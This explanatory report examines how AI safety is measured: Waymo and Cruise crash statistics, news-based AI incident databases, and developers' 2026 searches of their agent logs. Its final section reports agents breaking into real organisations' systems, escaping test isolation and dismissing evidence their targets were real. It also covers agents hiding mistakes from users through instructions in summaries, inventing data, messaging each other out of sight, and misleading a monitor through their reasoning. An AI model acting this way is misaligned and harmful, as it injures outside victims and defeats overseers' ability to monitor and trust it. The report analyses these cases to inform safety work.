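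About 35% of Cruise's crashes passed the police test, compared with 18% to 19% for the other companies. The difference could mean that Cruise's crashes were more serious or that it reported fewer minor ones.

### Waymo and human drivers

In the main peer-reviewed comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles. They work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. They took Waymo's crash data from its federal reports up to January 2025 and compared it with police data on human drivers.

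Researchers comparing Waymo with human drivers chose human crashes that matched Waymo's vehicle type, road type and locations, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They also corrected for human crashes that are never reported to the police. If police record two human injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi company has 0.6, the company's rate looks 70% lower. But if a third of human injury crashes go unreported, the true human rate is three per million miles, and the company's rate is 80% lower. The correction is reasonable because Waymo must report crashes that an ordinary driver might not, but it relies on a national estimate of how many human crashes go unreported.

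Waymo had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark for any reported injury, for airbag deployment, and for suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). People usually report airbag crashes, so the airbag result depends less on the correction for underreporting.

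Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting by removing trivial robotaxi crashes instead of adding unreported crashes by human drivers. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. A count of 64 is compatible with an expected count of 49 to 82, so the true reduction could be from 60% to 76%, allowing only for chance.

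Roughly 18% of Waymo's driverless crashes passed the police test, so the 64 that passed imply about 350 reported crashes, or 7 per million miles. Without that filter, comparing Waymo's federal reports per mile with police statistics would have suggested that its cars crashed nearly twice as often as human drivers.

The filter depends on the judgement of three researchers, who knew they were reading about automated cars. At least two had to agree on each case. They consider the method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. Their study, a preprint, still relies on the mileage Waymo reports. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as human drivers', which seems very unlikely.

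Waymo's advantage also varied by city. Its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. In Austin it was 4% above, though Waymo had driven few miles there. If one company ran Waymo's cars only in Phoenix and another ran them only in San Francisco, the first would appear much safer relative to human drivers, even though both used the same technology.

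### Objections to the Waymo comparisons

Some critics say the average human driver is too easy a standard because the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo's advantage might mostly come from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars also have. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Emergency braking therefore explains little of the gap. But some drivers of the newest cars are drunk or sleepy, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with an alert driver.

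Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). He has a point, because a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may never appear in an injury rate. California's new requirement to report stuck vehicles should help record such cases.

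When companies keep their mileage private, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types each company reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports. The mix can't show which company crashes more often, because a company that halved every type of crash would still have the same mix.

Another substitute for mileage is *quasi-induced exposure*, which counts crashes where someone else hit a blameless vehicle. It assumes that a car on the road for twice as long gets hit twice as often. Waymo's figures don't fit that assumption. Per mile, its cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often. Using those hits in place of miles would give a reduction of 85% instead of 91%. The error would favour a company whose cars brake abruptly and get hit more often, because the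 extra hits would look like extra miles.

### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published *Driving to Safety*, which calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the distance is

3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

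One estimate is that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years to provide enough evidence about severe outcomes. Less severe outcomes require much less driving because they are more common. The Phoenix figures below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers, from the newspaper article *Data*.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a rate no higher |
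|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury, Phoenix | 1.98 | 1.5 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death, Phoenix | 0.10 | 30 million |
| Road death, whole country | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That was 50 million more than in its previous report, so the total has almost certainly passed 275 million since. Its cars were involved in fatal crashes during those miles. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist near Phoenix ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

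Counting both deaths raises the 3 in the formula to 6.3 and the required distance to about 580 million miles. Other drivers started both crashes, but leaving the deaths out for that reason would be unfair unless the human figure also excluded crashes in which the driver was blameless. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and fast motorways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. Measuring a death rate to within 20%, rather than showing only that it is low enough, would take about 8.8 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's calculation, more than thirty times Waymo's total.

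The evidence on serious injuries is already much stronger. Waymo's cars had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix by the end of 2025. At the human rate, they would have had about seven crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's reported rate of 0.01 per million miles works out to about one. If its cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of so few of these crashes would be less than 1%.

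These totals combine miles driven by different versions of Waymo's system, because the company has changed its software and vehicles over time. If Waymo had introduced a major update before the latest 50 million miles, those miles could be enough to detect a large change in serious injuries, but they would provide very little evidence about deaths. A rival with two million miles could be compared only on ordinary injury crashes, even if it published data on every mile.

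## What AI incident counts drawn from news reports can show

Researchers calculate crash rates for self-driving cars from reports that companies must file and counts of miles driven. Most other uses of AI have neither mandatory reports nor a comparable measure of use, so researchers turn to databases built from the news. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from the public, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

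### How the databases select and merge events

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, which covers "harms or near harms". Editors review each submission and combine reports about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports.

Many of these incidents are not failures of an AI system. Of the five on the database's home page on 21 September 2026, only one was plainly a mistake by the AI, a medical scribe that added illegal drug use to a patient's record. In two others, police officers used a number-plate tracking system to follow women they knew. Another involved a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, and the last involved an attacker who had planned a stabbing with ChatGPT.

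The OECD's monitor finds events using Event Registry, a software service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Another OECD page gives figures of 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day, so it isn't clear how widely the monitor searches. According to The Living Library's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD separates incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, from hazards, which are potential dangers. Hazards are a broader category than near misses, because a danger can exist before anything has gone wrong.

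Searching the two databases for the same kind of incident can produce very different counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for their study of chatbots and self-harm. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, of which six were about individuals, three were about safety tests and three described a general pattern. The OECD's monitor had 77, up from 8 in 2024. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the monitor's entries, three individual cases remained for 2025 and one for 2024.

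Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They checked whether each OECD record described actual harm to which AI had contributed, and treated later lawsuits as part of the original incident. The merged dataset contains 9,001 incidents from between January 2016 and early September 2026. The OECD's monitor supplied 6,129 of them, more than twice as many as the other two databases combined.

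Merging reports of the same episode prevents double counting but hides the episode's scale. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real women and children. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) gives one estimate of the rate, 6,700 images an hour. A rule that counts each ongoing episode once would record all of those images as one incident.

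### The latest counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 a month, according to Help Net Security. That average is about ten times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

The newest entry in the AI Incident Database on 21 September 2026 was number 1,697. If the numbering has no large gaps, editors had added nearly 500 incidents in a little over eleven months, or about 44 a month, compared with 30 a month for 2025. Some of these incidents happened before 2026. In September, editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 and an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich. Any total for 2026 would therefore be provisional.

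### Press attention, novelty and delay

A news-based count depends on the same factors as any incident record, but journalists largely determine how likely an incident is to be reported. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He added that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage to the database.

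The database can also lead to news coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe how a 2026 post on its blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". Coverage like this may well prompt people to submit more cases.

Press attention can rise while accidents fall. Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian, and its collision reports to California dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the next six months, the risk score that Abraham and colleagues calculated from the AI Incident Database rose slightly, which they attribute to the extra coverage. The increase was small enough to be chance, but the score did not reflect the drop in collisions.

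Journalists also prefer new topics. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving people's interactions with chatbots, such as delusions, rose. The fall in discrimination incidents could mean that AI discriminated less or that journalists no longer considered such discrimination newsworthy. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so a theme's share can shrink only because another theme gets more attention.

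The delay before an incident is recorded varies by type. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, while half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 were recorded within a day. A chart of the latest months will therefore make deepfakes look more common relative to self-driving car incidents than they are. Many incidents can't be placed in the right month because their start date is missing. Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the date in the database for 865 of the 1,901 incidents in their main analysis. The OECD's monitor also has a break in its series, because the method described in OECD's *Event Registry data* applied only before November 2024.

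### MIT's test of language models as classifiers

Sorting incidents by kind and severity would make the counts more informative, but reading thousands of reports takes a lot of time. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has classified 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

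The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of this approach. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents by severity, cause, broad risk type, narrow risk type, and risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then settled their disagreements, and the researchers compared the agreed labels with those of eight language models.

For the two schemes with ordered levels, the researchers used a score called quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

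kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts' agreement score was 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels and 0.31 for severity, so their squared disagreements about severity were 69% as large as expected by chance.

Several models did at least as well as this human baseline on severity, cause and broad type of risk. On the AI Act's levels, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 propose clearer instructions, and with these the model reached the human baseline on all five schemes.

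That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them, and with only ten incidents, one changed label moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it measures how well two experts agreed before they talked, while the models were scored against the labels the two settled on together. Each expert would probably have matched those labels better than they matched each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

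Language models seem more dependable at identifying the kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with a human coder on 100 incidents and got a kappa of 0.92 across labels such as the type of risk, who suffered and which company provided the system, but they did not include severity. Poor severity labels can make a trend meaningless, as Abraham and colleagues found when they rated self-driving incidents by their impact on national security. None was rated "severe", although the incidents included fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018.

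### A model from disease surveillance

Abraham and colleagues estimate incident rates from the AI Incident Database using methods from health agencies, which also work with late and incomplete reports. They first add an estimate of recent incidents that have not been reported yet, then divide the total by a proxy for exposure. Where they can, they use Google search data to separate press attention from risk. They assign each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

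They tested the method on self-driving cars because they could check the results against the collision reports that California requires. The database's monthly counts barely correlated with the official ones (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.20. The phases based on the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

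California's mileage figures did allow a rough estimate of the incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles in the state, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate fell. Abraham and colleagues infer that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the counts. But a decline of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.27), and some of the incidents happened outside California.

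Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so for these the team used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and bookmark projects they like. They added up the stars of eight deepfake programs and halved the weight of each star every two years. Their model of 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 is roughly

expected incidents = star index × e^(trend + 0.63 × search interest)

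where search interest is in standard deviations from its average. A month one standard deviation above average would have 88% more incidents than otherwise (e^0.63 = 1.88), though the evidence for this effect is weak too (p = 0.12).

The raw number of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, too late to explain it. The star index is a doubtful measure of exposure, because one fraudster can use a program thousands of times and commercial deepfake services have no stars. From February to September 2025, incidents reached their highest level, 13.2 a month, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had multiplied. Abraham and colleagues don't settle whether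 deepfakes had become less risky or the star index, the denominator, had merely grown faster than the number of incidents.

Abraham and colleagues describe their results as patterns of reporting, not true incident rates, and conclude that a model alone can't determine the phase. They want panels of experts to decide, with the model as one input. To show this could work, they read the self-driving entries themselves and picked out Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. As they acknowledge, these are changes in how many cars were on the road. They also knew the industry's history beforehand, so the exercise gives little evidence that experts could spot a change in risk as it happened.

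### Usage against incidents

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* whether AI incidents are growing faster than AI usage. The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI being insurable.

Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database about generative AI or the most advanced models, lawsuits over such systems, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, such as banned accounts and content reported to child-protection authorities. Their usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which is given double weight. They scaled each series to equal 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year.

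| Incidents | Usage | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Ratio at the end (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full index, 2023–2025 | Full index | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | 20% |
| AI Incident Database | Business spending | About 2-fold | 25-fold | 9% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | About 3-fold | 25-fold | 12% |
| OpenAI's disclosures, 2024–2025 | ChatGPT messages | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 88% |

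Incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years on the full index. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception relied only on the two companies' disclosures, which were largely missing for 2023.

This check shows that no single series produced the result, but it can't detect a bias that several of them share. If the true incident rate had stayed constant, incidents would have grown 19-fold along with usage. If the share of incidents that reached the record had also dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, the index would still have shown a 3.8-fold rise. Such a drop is quite possible, because newspapers won't print 19 times as many stories about chatbot errors. Trout and colleagues suspect that incidents increasingly go unreported in the AI Incident Database as AI becomes routine.

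The OpenAI comparison is the closest to a real rate, since both figures come from the same company, and that figure fell by only an eighth. It is still hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have detected more violations by looking harder, and the disclosures include harm it prevented as well as harm that occurred.

Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". They have only three yearly data points, and they warn that the incident index mixes actual harms, near misses and legal claims. The usage figures mostly reflect consumers, but the insurers Trout and colleagues advise are more concerned with businesses. The ratio also leaves out the size of losses, which they believe is rising, from a typical 2022 story about an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy to families' lawsuits over deaths by 2025.

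### Why a table of developers is not a safety ranking

Comparing developers' safety by counting their incidents is difficult because, according to Booth, the developer is unknown for more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Atherton says that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, for example, the reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool the scammers used to make it. Meta's count may therefore include incidents that began with another company's model.

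The labels can mislead even when the companies are known. In one incident, hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, and the AI Incident Database listed the hackers as "deployers" alongside Meta. For every incident, Allmendinger and colleagues had to work out again which organisation provided the system and which used it.

Popularity and fame distort the ranking further. Suppose developer A has 800 million users and one harmful failure per million users, while developer B has 40 million users and three failures per million. A then has 800 failures and B has 120. If A is more famous and journalists cover one in 20 of its failures but only one in 60 of B's, the database will contain 40 incidents for A and 2 for B. A would look twenty times worse, although its failure rate per user is a third of B's. Dividing by users would reduce the error but not remove it, because both developers would then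 have 0.05 recorded incidents per million users and look equally safe.

### What news-based records do well

Incident reports can reveal a new kind of failure without showing how often it happens. One report of an AI medical scribe inventing a patient's drug use is enough reason for a hospital to start checking its own scribe's notes. The databases also preserve the details of each case, so a researcher can look for others with the same cause. For a well-defined type of harm, the number of carefully confirmed cases also sets a minimum for the true total.

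News reports also cover harms that companies don't disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to investors in filings with the US securities regulator. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company never mentioned, before or after, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention any risk of that type in its filings just before and after the changes.

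## What AI developers found in their own logs

Reporters and regulators seldom see what an AI agent does in its developer's own tests, but developers keep transcripts and can search them months later. Anthropic and OpenAI searched theirs on a large scale in 2026, and most of what the public knows about agents breaking into outside systems comes from those searches.

### Anthropic's searches, from July to October

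Before July 2026 Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, stopped running them the same day, and by 24 July had found three break-ins among 141,006 runs. It tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of them when it published its findings on 30 July.

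In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then entered the systems of one victim, a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped after it identified its target as real. When Anthropic later restarted that model from points partway through the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

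Anthropic also changed its mind about what caused the break-ins. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied on those statements, and that Mythos 5 in particular had explained away good evidence that its targets were real. Anyone sorting incidents by cause would have classified the same transcripts differently in July and September.

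The July search used an AI agent to go through the transcripts and missed a set of them. Anthropic found a fourth break-in in that set in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the break-in happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but a flaw in the test kept it running. The model then gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

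Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of agents working for other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude reviewed these and found the four known break-ins again, but no other case as severe.

Finding the same four break-ins again is only mildly reassuring. A search that catches half of all break-ins would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. These four were also unusually alike, since they all happened in tests built by the same company, Irregular.

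A model's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads the transcript. Anthropic tested one of its routine monitors, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The 481-million search caught this break-in, but it might have missed a milder case with equally persuasive reasoning.

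The October report covered such milder cases. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* lists four kinds: exploiting flaws in other organisations' software, submitting sensitive forms, getting around access restrictions, and getting around limits on the models' own web tools. Most of the cases happened during tests. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Mythos 5 needed data for a statistics task and took it from a state agency's website without paying the required fee. A model also filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, but nobody processed them, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

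### Three in 141,000 and four in 481 million

Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The first rate is about 2,600 times the second, even though both describe the same company's models and the second count includes all three break-ins from the first.

If the first rate had applied to all 481 million transcripts, the wider search should have found about 10,000 break-ins. It found none that Anthropic didn't already know about, so the extra transcripts must have carried far less risk. About 98% of all the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, which a model needs to break into systems online. Dividing the number of break-ins by the 9.2 million transcripts that did show signs of access gives a third rate, one break-in per 2.3 million transcripts.

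The 141,006 runs are a better measure of exposure, because they were all cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online. But the break-ins needed more than possible internet access. In all seven runs behind the four incidents, the model had instructions to attack something and a connection was open that nobody had intended. The failure rate should be based on the number of runs that met both conditions, which neither total measures. Seven failures would be 0.7% of 1,000 such runs, or 0.014% of 50,000. The rate was probably higher among runs in which the model couldn't reach its proper target, as happened in three of the four incidents.

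The fourth break-in came from the set of transcripts that the July search missed, so it cannot be added to the first calculation to give four in 141,006.

Transcripts also cover very different amounts of work. Each of the seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, while a single transcript among the 481 million may be the log of a helper agent that finished in minutes. A rate per hour of agent activity would account for this difference, as when the nuclear industry counts shutdowns per hour of operation.

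The rate depends just as much on how bad an action must be to count. Late in Mythos 5's training, Anthropic's classifiers flagged about 2% of episodes (single attempts at a task) for mildly biased reasoning, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning, correctly, that a website was fake. The milder behaviour was about 80 times as common. Anthropic saw nothing in training nearly as severe as the Mythos 5 break-in.

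### What OpenAI disclosed

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that its systems had been broken into, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. During cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the models got out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

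OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the case. They spent a total of six days at the company and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR has an initial eight weeks to examine Anthropic's four break-ins, which the two sides can extend.

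Without seeing any of OpenAI's logs, another group of outside researchers, led by the Nightingale Collective, found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Next Web called the evidence that the posts came from OpenAI's agents circumstantial, because it rested partly on account names and on traffic from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. But the day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports.

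Later in September OpenAI published six more cases. The discovery dates below come from Financial Express.

| OpenAI discovered it on | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Agents working on a shared task put their files on public websites |
| 25 May | A model used an access key without permission, then invented figures and presented them as real data |
| 25 May | A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it in an answer |
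| 25 May | Models in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal system |
| 9 July | Models put instructions in their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user |
| 9 August | An unreleased model put unrelated instructions in 27 task summaries |

OpenAI had known about the oldest of these for five months. The messages it discovered in May now look like a precursor to the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on a message board. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the models responsible had been leaving each other messages since May. If OpenAI had published its discovery at the time, Anthropic might have started its search two months earlier, before some of its own break-ins happened.

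OpenAI's new policy is to publish such cases soon after it observes them, even if it hasn't fully fixed the problem. Previously it waited until it had collected several. Each report is supposed to cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI found the case, how far it investigated, what it still doesn't know and what it plans to do. The policy should make individual reports more useful, but it also means that monthly counts from before and after September aren't comparable, because OpenAI will probably publish more cases per month after the change regardless of how its models behave. Financial Express gives a count for only one of the six cases, the 27 summaries, and gives no total from which to calculate a rate.

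More disclosures followed within days. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and had accessed US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics and accessed files that weren't public.

A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The outlet had reported over the summer on breaches at three AI companies linked to a single vendor. If one vendor's mistakes led to incidents at several companies, those incidents are weaker evidence about the companies' models than the same number of unrelated incidents would be.

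### From event to discovery to notification

| Case | Event | Discovery | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | By early September |
| Earliest of the break-ins found in July | April | 24 July | 27 July, if reachable |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, disclosed 16 July; by OpenAI, 20 July | Already knew |
| Claude's invented murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
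| OpenAI's breach of the Australian portal | Not given | Not given | After 84 days |
| OpenAI agent evading network limits in training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Not applicable |

At Anthropic, nearly all of the delay came before discovery. The murder tip went unnoticed in the logs for 72 days, and Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the Philadelphia police still called the delay "unacceptable". OpenAI, by contrast, took between one and five months to publish its six September cases after finding them.

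The Next Web points out that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it, and that finding out is expensive. Few developers could afford to search 481 million transcripts. A developer that doesn't search its logs has nothing to report, so its record will appear better than that of a developer that does.

Live monitoring can cut the time it takes to discover an incident from months to minutes, though it doesn't always stop the incident. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the training run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

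### Tests that give models a chance to misbehave

The rates are far higher when evaluators deliberately create the conditions for misbehaviour. In the AI Security Institute's test with lowered safeguards, for example, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. According to KRDO, the models used fake identities to deceive real people and pressured a person whose approval they needed.

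Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published report on the model's testing, says the model tried to escape from a closed test environment 1.5% of the time. Mills adds Anthropic's caveat that the model could not solve the test tasks without escaping. The 1.5% is therefore how often the model tries to escape when it has no legitimate way to succeed, and the rate may be much lower when the task is possible.

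Anthropic also simulated the conditions of the summer's incidents and ran eight models in them. In one scenario, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In another scenario, the model couldn't finish a programming task without testing or crossing the boundary of its environment. The models are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

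| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic warns that the rates of harmful action are probably too high, because another AI system ran the scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had also correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake.

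An 82% rate in a simulation and a rate of one in 120 million in the logs are compatible. In the precursor formula, the simulation estimates the chance that a model does harm once the conditions for it exist, while the rate in the logs also depends on how often those conditions arise. Suppose a misconfigured, unsolvable hacking exercise turns up once in a million runs, and a model does harm in 30% of them. The logs would then show 0.3 harmful runs per million. Careful test design could reduce that rate to almost zero without making the model any better behaved, so the rate could rise again if someone made a new mistake in the set-up.

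### What "tens of thousands" counts

The largest figure in circulation is tens of thousands of incidents under investigation. It comes from the unnamed sources in Mills's 26 September article for the news site Axios. They were counting cases in which models took steps that "outside evaluators would consider problematic". Tom's Hardware repeated the figure and credited Axios, so the two articles count as one source.

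The total mixes very different events. It covers internal testing and real use at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and includes successful and failed attempts to get past restrictions, set up message boards, hijack websites and avoid monitors. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A failed escape attempt in such a test counts as one incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face presumably does too.

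Mills writes that the sheer number of cases suggests a problem "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knows. That would follow if most of the cases resembled the published break-ins, but this is unlikely for Anthropic's own models, because its search of 481 million transcripts found only four break-ins. The number is unsurprising if it includes mild cases. Anthropic flagged biased reasoning in 2% of episodes late in Mythos 5's training, and at that rate one million training episodes would produce 20,000 cases. Mills's sources expect the total to keep growing, and it will as long as people keep searching.

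METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a much narrower rule and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. One part of the list has 24 incidents that METR found in public documents. METR believes most of these incidents happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post the other three. This split mainly reflects which company had published detailed descriptions, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

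### Worse behaviour or better searching

Disclosures have risen since July mostly because developers searched their logs. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI's case prompted it to look, and the first two victims it contacted had noticed nothing. The fourth case it found was the oldest. Each wider search then found milder behaviour, as one would expect if it had been in the logs all along.

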